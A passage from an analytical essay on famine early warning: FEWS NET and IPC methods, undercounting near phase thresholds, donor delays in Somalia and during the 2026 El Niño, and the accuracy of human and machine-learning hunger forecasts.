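Some famine warnings also come from the list of events in the last step. FEWS NET (2025) says its analysts announce a "risk of Famine" when an alternative scenario has a credible, or "moderate", chance of happening and would probably end in Famine. The statement covers up to eight months, and the analysts reassess it at least every four months. FEWS NET puts no number on "moderate", so "risk of Famine" has the same weakness as the UN agencies' "reasonable worst-case scenario".

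Critics also point out that nobody can calculate a Brier score without probabilities. Evaluators can still compare the projected phase with the phase analysts assign later, and the accuracy of FEWS NET's projections is known mainly from such comparisons. Aid makes these comparisons less reliable, for the reasons that apply to any forecast people act on. According to Button, FEWS NET wants to build a database of its past assumptions, which may allow a better test. Evaluators could then check the assumptions one by one, starting with those that aid can't affect, such as rainfall. A forecaster whose rainfall and price assumptions are repeatedly wrong has a problem, even if the final phase was right. Analysts could follow the eight steps and still add a probability to each assumption and to the result, and I see no good reason for them not to.

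### How the IPC reaches agreement

FEWS NET's analysts work as one organisation, whereas the IPC asks many organisations to agree. Under the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), each country has a working group, which the government hosts where feasible. Its members come from ministries, UN agencies and charities, and have expertise in areas such as nutrition, markets, livestock and climate. The group compares surveys and other evidence with a table of thresholds for each phase, and gives an area the most severe phase that at least 20% of its people have reached. Indicators often conflict, so the members have to argue about which to believe.

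Analysts using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) don't need to be unanimous. An organisation that still disagrees can have its minority view documented and passed to decision makers. If the dispute is about Phase 4, it can ask for an outside review. A Famine classification always goes through a special review.

The group also grades its evidence with one to three stars. To classify current conditions, it needs the following:

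| Evidence level | Direct evidence on food consumption or livelihoods | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One star, acceptable | One piece, somewhat reliable | Four pieces |
| Two stars, medium | One reliable piece, or two somewhat reliable | Five pieces |
| Three stars, high | Two reliable pieces | Six pieces |

A reliable survey must use a sound method and come from the current season. For the usual sampling designs, a sound method means at least 150 cases or 25 clusters of households. With one star, the group may classify the area but may not publish how many people are in each phase. The evidence for a projection can be at most 12 months old when the projection ends, so an eight-month projection has to start from evidence no more than four months old. This rule will be harder to meet as agencies conduct fewer surveys.

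Stars are easy to misread as a measure of likelihood. They mostly grade what analysts know about the present, so a three-star projection can depend on a guess about rainfall that is no better than a coin toss. The labels for famine are clearer. In 2021 the IPC used "Famine Likely" for areas where the evidence was adequate but not reliable on all three measures of hunger, malnutrition and death, and told decision makers to act promptly while others looked for better data. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) distinguishes "Famine with solid evidence" from "Famine with reasonable evidence". This distinction is useful in a war, where surveyors often can't enter the worst-hit areas.

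The cycle takes one to three months, not counting planning. That is too slow for a flood but acceptable for a donor who plans eight months ahead. According to the manual, building consensus takes time, sometimes fails, and is harder in places with rigid hierarchies.

Consensus is also open to pressure. A government that hosts the working group may not want the word famine attached to its country, and the IPC recommends showing results to key decision makers before the public sees them. The manual allows the group to reopen its analysis after this preview only if evidence supports the change, but officials who dislike a result get an early chance to dispute it. FEWS NET can publish a phase without the agreement of national partners, which gives donors a second opinion, but it depends on the US government.

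### What analysts noticed in East Africa

The commentary's main example comes from East Africa in 2022, when statistically representative surveys didn't show that some households had reached the most severe level of hunger. This was partly because of the Household Hunger Scale, which scores a household from 0 to 6 on how often it has gone without food in the past month. Analysts recognised the scale's shortcomings, so they also looked at reports of household debt, families selling livestock, and the physical condition of the animals. Together these showed early on how severe the crisis was, and Anderson told the University of Maryland that it would have come to light much later without human experts.

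I find the episode persuasive about surveys but less so about machines. Nobody ran a model alongside the analysts, so "much later" is a judgement by someone on one side of the argument. A model that used only the hunger scale would have failed, but engineers could also have given it data on livestock prices and debt. The University of Maryland also reports the commentary's view that analysts can weigh the credibility of sources and reconcile conflicting reports in ways an automated system can't. That is a strong claim about language models, which can read both field reports and numbers, and the episode doesn't test it.

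Noticing that something is wrong with the data may be harder to automate than correcting for it. FEWS NET once tried to track herds in East Africa from satellite pictures. Button recounts that the satellites passed at noon, when cattle shelter under trees, so the pictures showed no cattle. A programmer can correct for this once somebody knows about it, but until then an empty picture looks like a herd that has died or moved away. The same problem arises when a government price series stops without notice or one side in a war doctors figures. An analyst who knows the area can phone a trader and ask.

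A new kind of shock, such as the war in Ukraine, is difficult for analysts and models alike, but FEWS NET's analysts could reason from causes. They could trace the effect of lost wheat exports on bread prices and then on meals, without waiting for enough similar cases to learn from. Software can do some of this too, and FEWS NET plans to use the causal links it finds in its old reports for this purpose. Moving a model to a new region is a similar problem. A model trained on herders and drought in the Horn of Africa would probably do badly among coffee farmers and miners in Latin America.

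### What the official receives

An analyst's message can contain more than a phase or a percentage. In its June 2026 outlook, FEWS NET estimated that between 1.5 and 1.99 million people in Burkina Faso would need food aid, with need peaking in July and August. It identified them as mainly poor and displaced households in the insecure north and east, and expected new harvests to bring relief from October. It also stated that expected food aid would cover 50 to 75% of needs for at least a quarter of the population. That last detail matters to an official who is thinking of cancelling aid, because it shows that the outlook assumes the aid will arrive.

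Written assumptions also let a decision maker see when a forecast is out of date. If the analyst assumed that a port would stay open and it closes in week three, she knows the danger is higher without waiting for the next update. She couldn't tell this from a model's 30% alone. She can also ask the analyst why they expected the port to stay open and who told them.

This is most of what FEWS NET means by accountability, which Button describes as being able to explain how an analysis came about, why the analysts made certain assumptions, and what remains uncertain. Inbal Becker-Reshef, who co-wrote the commentary, adds that a new model can't start with trusted relationships with governments and aid organisations. Those relationships help analysts get data as well as be believed, since ministries and traders have to be willing to share what they know.

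A language model can also produce reasons and a list of assumptions, and can answer questions about them at any hour, but its reasons may have little to do with how it arrived at the number. Human experts make up reasons afterwards too, but FEWS NET's analysts have to commit to their assumptions before they choose a phase. Engineers could make a model work in the same order, but they couldn't make it responsible for the result, and an official whose decision goes wrong will want a person or an organisation to have vouched for the forecast. Analysts who start from a model's draft may also simply approve it, and assessing that risk will take experiments on how people use AI advice.

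### Analysts who count too few

Officials lose little by relying on analysts who correct a model's errors at random, but they lose more if the corrections consistently lean in one direction. In 2021 the IPC asked outside researchers to evaluate it. They interviewed more than 20 people who use or produce its figures and found a common belief that the IPC inflates the number of hungry people to attract money. The data suggested that it undercounts them.

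*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Michelson and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. An area moves from Phase 2 to Phase 3, the signal for urgent aid, when 20% of its people are in crisis. If working groups simply followed the evidence, the number of areas should change smoothly around that threshold. But there were 46% more areas than expected just below it, with around 15% of people in crisis, and 15 to 19% fewer areas than expected with 25% and 30% in crisis.

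For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the survey indicators that the working groups had used. Averaging those indicators put 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the working groups had counted 226.9 million. The gap is 66.2 million, so the IPC may have missed more than one in five people in urgent need. Areas near the 20% line account for only a small part of that gap.

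The working groups' estimates were lower than the average of the indicators in 25 of the 27 rounds of analysis. Some indicators fit some places badly, and a group with local knowledge may be right to discount them, but the researchers got the same result when they left out any single indicator. The groups may also have allowed for aid on its way, but in Afghanistan, the only country with enough data to check, that explained little if any of the difference. Local knowledge also seems unlikely to explain why so many districts fall just below an administrative threshold.

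The undercounting was larger when the indicators disagreed more. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, says she thinks the groups fear being accused of exaggerating, "so, when in doubt, they undercount". If she is right, the analysts are making the hidden judgement about false alarms and missed crises that supporters of probabilities warn about, and their caution would also affect any trigger that releases money at Phase 3.

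This is consistent with the East Africa episode, where analysts raised the severity at the extreme end of the scale. The study found no undercounting for Phase 4 and above, where the guidance is more straightforward. Analysts' judgement may help most with rare, severe cases and do harm near a threshold where money is at stake.

The researchers want automation to support the consensus process without replacing it. One way would be to publish the model's figure beside the analysts' figure, with the reason for any change. A record of these changes would show whether they improve the forecasts. Suppose a model gives 20 districts a 30% chance of crisis, and analysts raise ten of them to 60% and lower the other ten to 10%. If crisis strikes five of the first ten and one of the others, the analysts' Brier score is 0.175 against the model's 0.21, and since lower is better, their changes helped. If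 it strikes three in each group, the analysts score 0.275 and the model still scores 0.21, so their changes made the forecast worse. At present the working groups deliberate in private. The IPC says its worksheets should be available on request, but these don't show who gave way to whom.

### When there are fewer analysts

A system that relies on people stops when nobody pays them. The United States set up FEWS NET in 1985, after the famine in Ethiopia, and funded it through its aid agency, USAID. The Trump administration's stop-work orders caused its closure in early 2025, as GBH's *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025) recounts, and the administration went on to dismantle USAID. The closure also damaged the IPC's data gathering, according to Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?*

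When FEWS NET came back that June, it called the closure "a brief pause". Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that its contractors were restarting work gradually and that the State Department would take over its management. Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts* described FEWS NET as running at reduced capacity, which hurt users such as an adviser in El Salvador who had long passed its bulletins on to farmers.

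FEWS NET publishes regular outlooks again, but with gaps in coverage. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) found that Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen were missing from the system's August 2026 brief on food aid needs, after the administration had cut aid to all three. About 6.5 million people in Somalia faced acute food insecurity at the time. FEWS NET had also published nothing on Gaza since the autumn of 2025. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, thinks the administration didn't want its own system to document the damage. The State Department attributed changes in coverage to need, policy priorities, access and cost, and told NPR on 31 August that reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

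Supporters of automation can reasonably say that a model nobody adjusts by hand, such as Conflict Forecast, is cheaper to keep running. But a model's owner can drop a country from its map just as easily, and food models need the same household surveys that the cuts have reduced. In the March 2026 round of food analysis in West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries could supply newly collected data, according to preliminary reports in Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026). A model would still produce a figure for the other 16, and an official might not realise how little new data supported it. FEWS NET's map of East Africa showed Somalia as a grey outline last August, which at least made the gap obvious.

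## The case that warnings fail for political reasons

Sceptics also use Somalia as their main example. Between August 2010 and July 2011, FEWS NET and FSNAU, the FAO unit that monitors hunger in Somalia, published 78 bulletins on the growing crisis and briefed aid agencies and donors more than 50 times. The UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Hunger killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, more than half of them children under five, according to FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* (2013).

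Sceptics conclude that officials often understand a warning and still choose not to act on it. Bailey (2012) makes this argument most fully in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a report for the think tank Chatham House based on interviews with 30 donor, agency and early-warning staff. If an official pays for a crisis that never comes, her superiors can easily trace the waste to her. If she pays too late, she shares the blame with every other donor. If she pays early and prevents a famine, she gets little credit, because she can't prove that it would have happened. One aid worker told Bailey that asking for early funding meant asking donors' staff "to put their jobs on the line".

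Blame can raise an official's threshold for acting far above the one that is best for taxpayers. Suppose she expects one unit of blame for funding a response to a crisis that doesn't come and *b* units for failing to act before one that does. If the probability of a crisis is *p*, her expected blame is 1 − *p* if she acts and *pb* if she waits, so she minimizes blame by acting only when *p* is above 1/(1 + *b*). If both mistakes bring equal blame, her threshold is 50%. If she shares the blame for a missed crisis with others and her part falls to a quarter of a unit, her threshold is 80%.

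Taxpayers would want her to act at a much lower probability. Bailey cites estimates that early action against a drought in Wajir, in northern Kenya, would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action made the emergency response unnecessary, the cost-loss rule would justify it at any risk above 33% in Wajir and 13% in southern Ethiopia. A well-calibrated 60% forecast is above both thresholds but below the official's 80%. She already understands the forecast, so explaining it more clearly wouldn't change her decision.

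### Two famines foretold in Somalia

The warnings of 2010 and 2011 became more specific over time. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) recounts that in August 2010 FEWS NET forecast poor rains because of a developing La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa. In February it warned that poor rains from April to June could cause a severe crisis, and in March it warned of famine. The rains then failed. Donors had given $309 million by the day of the famine declaration and gave another $316 million in the following month. By then deaths had probably already peaked, according to *Facing famine*, a study of how Somalis lived through the famine.

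Aid agencies also held back, leaving their joint appeal for money almost unchanged during the first half of 2011. One person told Bailey that launching a bigger appeal when donors had met only 35% of the existing one "would have looked ridiculous". Donors could then point to an appeal that showed no sign of an emergency.

The Australian foreign ministry's *Evaluation of Australia's response to the Horn of Africa humanitarian crisis, 2011* found that staff in Nairobi and Canberra saw the danger early in the year and secured some money, but grants made before the famine declaration came to only about 8% of what Australia gave in 2011. According to the evaluation, donors recognised the warnings but didn't act on them, for several reasons. Somalia had had bad years before without a famine. Without a declaration, donors found it hard to justify putting one crisis ahead of another. Australia was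 also new to the region and looked to Britain and the United States, which were slow too.

The evaluation supports the sceptics only in part. Officials who thought Somalia would pull through, as it had before, judged the risk to be lower than the analysts did. A warning that compared the risk that year with that in a normal year might have changed their minds. An aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year", so officials could learn little from a red map.

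The war in southern Somalia was a different kind of obstacle. The armed group al Shabaab controlled the worst-hit areas and barred WFP, which had already withdrawn in January 2010 after attacks on its staff. US law made it a crime to give al Shabaab material support, and aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached it. Funding for the area fell by half between 2008 and 2011. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, argue that agencies can respond in time only if they have a presence in the area, access to the people in need, and enough money, staff and legal protection. Agencies had difficulty with all five before the famine, and no forecast could have supplied them.

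Ten years later, donors had a second chance. In 2018 the World Bank and OCHA had launched a new approach to anticipatory action that combined machine learning with faster funding, and they chose Somalia for its first trial because the country had so much data. By late 2021 two rainy seasons in a row had ranked in the driest third on record, the autumn rains were failing across much of the country, and forecasters expected La Niña to last into 2022. *How do information problems constrain anticipating, mitigating, and responding to crises?* (Lentz and Maxwell, 2022) reports that in early December decision makers across the aid system still said they were unsure whether the time for anticipatory action had come. About $40 million had gone to anticipatory action during the year, 4% of the $1 billion plan for Somalia.

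Donors gave much more during 2022, and the UN never declared a famine. A study for Somalia's health ministry, the World Health Organization and UNICEF later estimated that the drought caused about 43,000 excess deaths that year. The response was better than in 2011, but it came too late to count as prevention.

Lentz and Maxwell think much of the officials' confusion was real. They draw on six studies with more than 400 interviews, in which officials described having too much information and too little that answered their questions. For example, an assessment of current hunger may look fairly normal while a forecast shows hunger getting much worse. Officials said they spent a lot of time tracking down sources, and that trying to reconcile them often delayed action. A sceptic would reply that officials who prefer to wait can always find two figures that seem to disagree.

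### The 2026 El Niño

The forecast this year was clearer than either Somali one. El Niño, a Pacific warming that shifts rainfall around the world, develops over months, and forecasters can see it coming. *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026), a newsletter article based on the agencies' own figures, reports that FAO and WFP launched their $202 million appeal on 18 June and had received about $40 million by 25 September. At the appeal's average of $23 a person, that would protect about 1.7 million of the 8.8 million people the appeal was meant for.

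On 21 October Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, released more than $50 million for 11 countries from the UN's emergency fund and called the next two weeks "the critical window to act". The following day Oxfam counted about $450 million available worldwide to prepare for and respond to the current El Niño. During the last comparable event, in 2015–16, agencies asked for $5 billion and donors gave about $2 billion. WFP estimates that the current El Niño could leave almost 49 million more people acutely hungry by the end of 2027.

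Honduras had a plan and $4 million agreed in advance, and in March a forecast triggered the release of the money to protect up to 65,000 people. On 22 September, after the first harvest had failed and while the second was failing, the UN and its partners appealed for $60 million to help 538,000. The trigger worked as intended, but the plan covered only about one in eight of the people who ended up needing help. A trigger removes the decision about when to pay, but donors still make a political decision beforehand about how much to set aside.

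The shortfall in the El Niño appeal is hard to blame on the wording. The appeal listed the actions, their cost and the number of people covered, and everyone involved knew when farmers would plant. But the shortfall doesn't show that donors ignored the forecast. Aid budgets were falling, and a donor that gave nothing for El Niño may have been paying for food in Sudan. Some donors may also have been waiting for a forecast of hunger in a particular district, which an El Niño forecast doesn't provide.

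### Warnings of war

Prevention has even fewer supporters in conflict, where success has no visible result. In *Warning Without Response*, an article for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Monnier, Benett and colleagues attribute failures to act on warnings to "action aversion" rather than weak evidence. Governments and donors ask for more data and certainty, and current crises take attention away from those that may never come. The article also gives two reasons unrelated to reluctance. Sometimes nobody has staff or money near the place at risk, and a system may detect early violence but not its cause, so officials don't know what to do.

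The European Union has tried to build a response into its warning system. *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024), a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, describes how it works. A statistical model ranks countries by the risk of violence over the next one to four years, and diplomats and intelligence staff add recent events that the model can't capture. Senior managers then choose about ten priority countries from a list of 20. EU delegations in those countries have to report on what they do, but they usually get no extra money and don't have to follow the recommendations.

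Bressan points to EU spending in three countries. The EU increased its crisis prevention spending in Georgia only after the 2008 war, made no serious preventive effort in Mali before the 2012 crisis, and increased its investment in Burkina Faso only from 2016, a year after the crisis there. These cases are better evidence about the EU's habits than about its warning system, which began in 2012, so only the Burkina Faso case could really test it. Outsiders can't do a better test because the EU doesn't publish its list of priority countries.

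Bressan doesn't accept that a lack of political will explains everything, since no one can expect governments to act on vague warnings from unclear sources. She summarises research by Christoph Meyer and colleagues, which found that persuasive warnings come from people officials trust and take account of the limits and trade-offs those officials face. For example, an analyst who has worked with a foreign minister before, and knows that she can send a mediator but can't cut off arms sales, can tell her what a mediator might achieve before the election instead of saying only that the country is "at high risk".

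### Other reasons to wait

Officials may also wait because another crisis seems more urgent. ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, reports that the Arab uprisings, the earthquake in Japan and a global recession all competed with the drought in 2011. UN appeals covered 26 million people in 2007 and raised almost three-quarters of the money they sought. By 2020 they covered 235 million and raised less than half. *Five levels of famine prevention* describes the resulting trade-off between needs donors can already see and future risks. Meeting the visible needs first is often defensible. At a 40% risk, for example, spending $85 million on early action in Wajir would save $103 million on average, and a donor could reasonably give up that gain of about a fifth to feed people who are starving now.

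Many warnings come without a plan for acting on them. In 2011 the agencies in Somalia had no joint plan for a famine, even after the famine declaration. Bailey found that field staff often emailed a warning to headquarters and felt they had done their part, while nobody at headquarters knew who was supposed to decide what to do. At one agency, staff were slow to raise the alarm over the wider drought because they feared overspending their budget and didn't know the agency had money for such cases. Disease warnings have the same problem. *Climate-informed surveillance for climate-sensitive infectious diseases in Somalia* cites a review of 64 warning and response systems, 80% of which responded only after cases had started to rise, and calls the gap in Somalia "institutional, not informational".

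Some officials don't trust the people warning them. Bailey describes a spiral in which donors suspect agencies of overstating needs and discount their figures, and the agencies expect the discount and ask for more. The 2025 study of IPC assessments found undercounting, so the suspicion was wrong in that case, but it isn't always wrong. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher, 2008) suggests that analysts whose job is to imagine wars will tend to overestimate the risk, because a scenario that comes easily to mind seems more likely. The EU's modellers tuned their system to raise false alarms rather than underestimate a danger. An official who knows this has some reason to discount the figures, but she will then discount accurate warnings too.

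Governments of threatened countries can add to the doubt. Bailey reports in *Managing Famine Risk* that Ethiopia's government routinely lowered its yearly estimates of food aid needs, which caused delays when it had to raise them again. Lentz and Maxwell describe analysts in South Sudan who toned down their findings or left famine out. A donor who compares a figure lowered for political reasons with an aid agency's much higher one mistakes the difference for a scientific dispute.

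Uncertainty can delay officials even when they aren't using it as an excuse. Woocher explains that people often prefer a gamble to a certain loss of similar size. Many would choose a 25% chance of losing $10 million later over paying $2 million now, although the gamble costs half a million more on average. Officials in Kenya were willing to act on an uncertain forecast when the step was small. A study that Oxfam cites found that they used forecasts to store food in advance but often didn't rely on them to expand aid.

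Governments can also use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. *Managing Famine Risk* calls delay "often a politically rational strategy" for governments, who may dislike the country's rulers, fear that hostile groups will take the aid, or hope that another donor will pay. None of them would give these reasons in public, but they can always say that the forecast is uncertain, which is nearly always true. Bressan mentions analysts who think it only matters whether an event is more likely than not. Mueller and Rauh's model kept costs lowest with a threshold of 4.7%, so a ministry that waited for 51% would almost never try to prevent a war.

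### What a better warning could change

The sceptics' own interviews contain some evidence against their case. A donor told Bailey that FEWS NET's February 2011 warning was "not useful to unlock resources", and an early-warning provider complained that donors cared only about total deaths. At least some donors wanted a different kind of forecast. Bailey recommends that forecasters estimate the malnutrition and deaths that would occur if nobody acts, which would also give officials who fund an early response a figure to measure their success against.

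Lentz and Maxwell would start from the action and work back to the information it requires. If a project to feed livestock takes six months to set up, a forecast two or three months ahead comes too late, and a rougher forecast six months ahead would be better. A warning like this might tell the head of a donor's Africa department that she must approve money for seed by 1 February if it is to reach farmers before the April rains. It would put the risk of famine by July at 40%, compared with 5% in a normal year. It would also say that if she waits to see whether the rains fail, the only option left will be emergency food, which costs about three times as much. She could still refuse, but she couldn't claim that she didn't know a decision was due.

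A written record of who received the warning would expose officials to more blame for refusing to act. One person told Bailey that there was often no paper trail to show whether anyone had made a decision. Bailey wants agencies and donors to record each decision and the reason for it, including decisions not to respond. In the blame calculation, a record that raised the blame for a missed crisis from a quarter of a unit to a full unit would lower the official's threshold from 80% to 50%. A written assurance that halved the blame for a false alarm would lower it further, to 33%, about the level that suits taxpayers in Wajir. *Famine Response Needs Better Science Communication*, from The Communication Initiative, summarises a 2011 editorial in which the science journalist David Dickson asked for assurances of this kind. He also thought FEWS NET's one-page alerts were a model of clear writing,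 but they hadn't been enough.

Keeping records of warnings has drawbacks. Officials who expect to be held to a written warning may ask for a phone call instead. Analysts may warn more often to protect themselves, which would mean more false alarms. Governments that dislike their place on a published list may pressure whoever drew it up, and the main international aid agencies hesitated to publish their own risk register for that reason. No record or assurance would have reopened southern Somalia to WFP or suspended US counter-terrorism law. Only governments could do that, and the United States partly relaxed its restrictions once famine had been declared.

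### Cause or pretext

Interviews can't show whether uncertainty delays officials or only gives them an excuse for delay, because officials would say they were unsure in either case. Seal and Bailey mainly blame politics for the failure in 2011, but they also list trouble with probabilistic warnings among the reasons.

The timing of funding is better evidence. If uncertainty were the main obstacle, funding should rise as a forecast becomes more certain. In Somalia the danger became much more certain between February and June 2011, as the rains failed, but funding hardly rose. It doubled only after the famine declaration. The declaration removed the remaining doubt about how bad things were, but it also put Somalia on television, which made doing nothing embarrassing, so either effect could explain the increase.

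Donors responded slowly to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2000, when they were frustrated by its war with Eritrea. In 2003, after Ethiopia had become an ally in the US war on terror, they responded faster and gave more. The two crises differed in other ways, so the comparison shows only that politics probably mattered. A larger study could compare what donors gave to friendly and unfriendly countries with similar forecasts.

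A cleaner test would ask officials to write down, before the season, what probability or event would lead them to release money. Researchers would then check what each official did when it came. If she released the money, she had been waiting for information, but if she asked for another survey, she probably had another reason for waiting. Researchers could also offer officials a cheap survey or a small step that is useful whether or not the crisis comes, such as repairing wells. An official who is unsure should usually accept, while one looking for a pretext to delay gains nothing from learning more.

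## How accurate and well calibrated crisis forecasts are

An official may hesitate over a forecast because they doubt it is right. Publishing probabilities is justified only if, for example, events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and few evaluators of crisis forecasts have tested this. Most have counted how often forecasts named the right category, because few forecasters have published probabilities for long enough to build a record that can be tested.

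A forecasting system's score should also be compared with that of a simple baseline rule. Conditions in most places change little from one season to the next, so a rule that always predicts no change will usually do well. A forecasting system is worth its cost if it beats that rule, especially in the places that do change.

### FEWS NET's record

*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) assessed the outlooks that FEWS NET had published since 2016 for 24 African countries and Yemen. It compared the food insecurity phase projected for each area over the next few months with the phase that FEWS NET's analysts assigned in the following report. The projections were right 78% of the time. Predicting that every area would stay in its previous phase was right about 76% of the time, and predicting that it would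 repeat its phase from the same season a year earlier was right 67% of the time.

About 24 of every 100 areas changed phase between reports. If FEWS NET called ten of those changes correctly, then to get 78 areas right overall, it must also have projected a change in eight of the 76 areas that stayed the same. However many changes it projected correctly, it projected nearly as many in areas where nothing changed. Officials may still prefer its projections to the no-change rule, which can never warn of a new crisis, but they should expect many of the projected changes not to happen.

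Some countries are much harder to forecast than others. Accuracy was about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. Uganda is food secure most of the time, so a projection of Phase 1 there is usually right. In Somalia, analysts did especially badly in late 2019, when rain far above average ended a long drought and flooded people out of their homes. Fighting explains most of the errors in South Sudan.

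*Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) identified weather and conflict as the main sources of uncertainty across the Greater Horn of Africa, with weather forecasts contributing twice as much as conflict. FEWS NET's projections were least accurate in conflict zones and in seasons with complex weather, such as the 2015–16 El Niño. Officials using its projections during the present El Niño should allow for lower accuracy.

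*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) found that the projections were 84% accurate for 25 African countries between 2009 and 2020. Accuracy fell sharply as hunger got worse, and the projections were too severe more often than too mild. The 84% is not comparable with the later 78% because it is based on counting grid squares, and a large area with a single phase fills many squares.

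Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, found the same pessimism in Somalia between 2017 and 2025, and compared FEWS NET with the IPC's national working groups:

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Usual time ahead | 4 to 8 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Right phase | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |

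Both were right less than half the time when they projected Phase 3 or 4. After a projection of Phase 4, a milder phase was more common than Phase 4. A donor who sees Phase 4 on next season's map of Somalia should therefore assume the chance of Phase 4 is below 50%, although it is labeled the most likely outcome.

The projections may be less pessimistic than they appear. Aid that follows a projection can keep a district out of Phase 4, and the later assessments that evaluators treat as true undercount hunger near the Phase 3 threshold. Both make a good projection look too severe. But the largest errors came near the end of major droughts or just after them, when analysts seem to have expected hunger to last longer than it did.

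Seyffer and colleagues consider a precautionary bias appropriate in humanitarian work, because missing a crisis is worse than overestimating one. Supporters of probability forecasts would reply that an official should apply that caution herself when she sets her threshold for acting. If the analysts have already built caution into the forecast, she may unknowingly apply it twice.

The bias also affects triggers. The IFRC's drought aid in Zimbabwe has two triggers, first an El Niño forecast and then a projection of Phase 4. In some southern and central districts of Somalia, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or 5 in 20 to 30% of months, while the IPC did so in 10% or fewer. When FEWS NET went offline in 2025, an agency that switched to the IPC's projections and kept its threshold would have unintentionally made its trigger much less sensitive.

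Nobody can check whether FEWS NET's famine warnings are well calibrated, because its *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) gives no percentage for the "moderate" chance of famine that prompts a warning. If famine followed one in ten of the warnings, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the analysts had judged the risk correctly, because "moderate" might mean 10% or 40%.

### Models that predict hunger

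The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) leads work on one of the larger machine-learning models. According to the Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis*, one version was trained on more than 13,000 observations of areas within 38 countries and uses prices, weather and conflict events to forecast IPC phases up to a year ahead. In 2026 the researchers extended the work to 52 countries, training the model on the three years before 2025 and testing it on 2025. Three and six months ahead, it identified 87 to 89% of the areas that turned out to be in Phase 3 or worse, and about 70% of its alerts were correct.

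Whether these figures are good depends on how common Phase 3 was in the test areas, which the published summary leaves out. The researchers combined the two figures into a score called F2, which gives more weight to catching crises than to avoiding false alarms, and got 0.83 to 0.84. Issuing an alert for every area would score 0.84 if 51% of the areas were in crisis, and higher if more were. A share that high is quite possible, since countries tend to run IPC analyses where hunger is already a problem.

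The summary's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. For estimates of current conditions, it reports 55% accuracy, with 92.9% of crises caught and 61% of alerts correct. Yes-or-no alerts with those last two figures would be at least 58% accurate, so "accuracy" must mean something stricter here, perhaps getting the exact phase right. Accuracy rises to 63% for forecasts three months ahead. Forecasts normally get worse the further ahead they look, so the tests at different horizons probably covered different areas or used different cut-offs.

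Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, in *Reading between the lines*, describe a model that looks for early signs of hunger in more than 11 million news articles by tracking mentions of nearly 170 risk factors, such as pests, drought and rising food prices. It predicts the IPC phase of each district every month, up to 12 months ahead. They report that it was 46% more accurate than existing systems in a pilot covering 37 countries.

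If FEWS NET is the comparison, that percentage can't refer to the share of phases that a system gets right, because 46% more than 78% would be over 100%. The number of countries covered is unclear too. The World Bank also gives 37, but the abstract of the published study, which Marginal Revolution's *Better predicting food crises* (2023) quotes, gives 21.

The study's main example comes from Yambio county in South Sudan, where news mentions of pests peaked in September 2016, during an invasion of crop-eating armyworms. Five months later the county moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3. The model predicted the change three months ahead, while satellite measurements of vegetation showed damage only one month ahead. To judge the method, an official would also need to know how many counties had a burst of pest stories but no crisis afterwards.

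A model may also do well only in some places. The machine-learning model for the Horn of Africa in Busker (2024) performed about as well as FEWS NET in herding areas but badly in crop-farming areas.

All these tests of food models used past data. Researchers who exclude a year from the training data still know what happened that year, and they can try several versions of a model and report the best. FEWS NET's score of 78% is more trustworthy in this respect, because its analysts published every projection before anyone knew the outcome. The news model's developers plan weekly forecasts for 78 countries, which would allow the same kind of test.

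### CERES and its promise

One new system publishes the kind of forecast that advocates of probabilities ask for. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes software that calculates, every week for 43 countries, the chance of Phase 3 or worse, Phase 4 or worse, and Famine within 90 days. Pedersen promises to keep every forecast in a public record that nobody can edit, and to score each one when its 90 days are over. He founded the company that sells subscriptions to CERES, so he has a commercial interest in its reputation, and he chose the model's weights and test cases. He discloses all of this, and the forecasts are free to read.

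CERES stands for Calibrated Early-warning and Risk Estimation System, but calibration is a goal that has not yet been demonstrated. The paper's main test uses four of the worst food crises of recent years, which Pedersen knew about when he set the model's weights. The model gave all four a high chance of Phase 3 or worse, and its Brier score was 0.0066. Forecasting 100% every time would have scored a perfect 0, because the test included no places without a crisis. Pedersen calls the test a sanity check and says it is not evidence of skill.

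An official should also look at the limits CERES places on its own output. The chance of Phase 4 or worse may not exceed 70% of the chance of Phase 3 or worse, and the chance of Famine may not exceed 45% of the chance of Phase 4 or worse. Together, these limits keep CERES from ever putting the risk of famine above 31.5%, even where famine is almost certain. The paper's sample record for Sudan breaks the first limit, giving Phase 4 or worse a 72.4% chance when the maximum is 67.6%.

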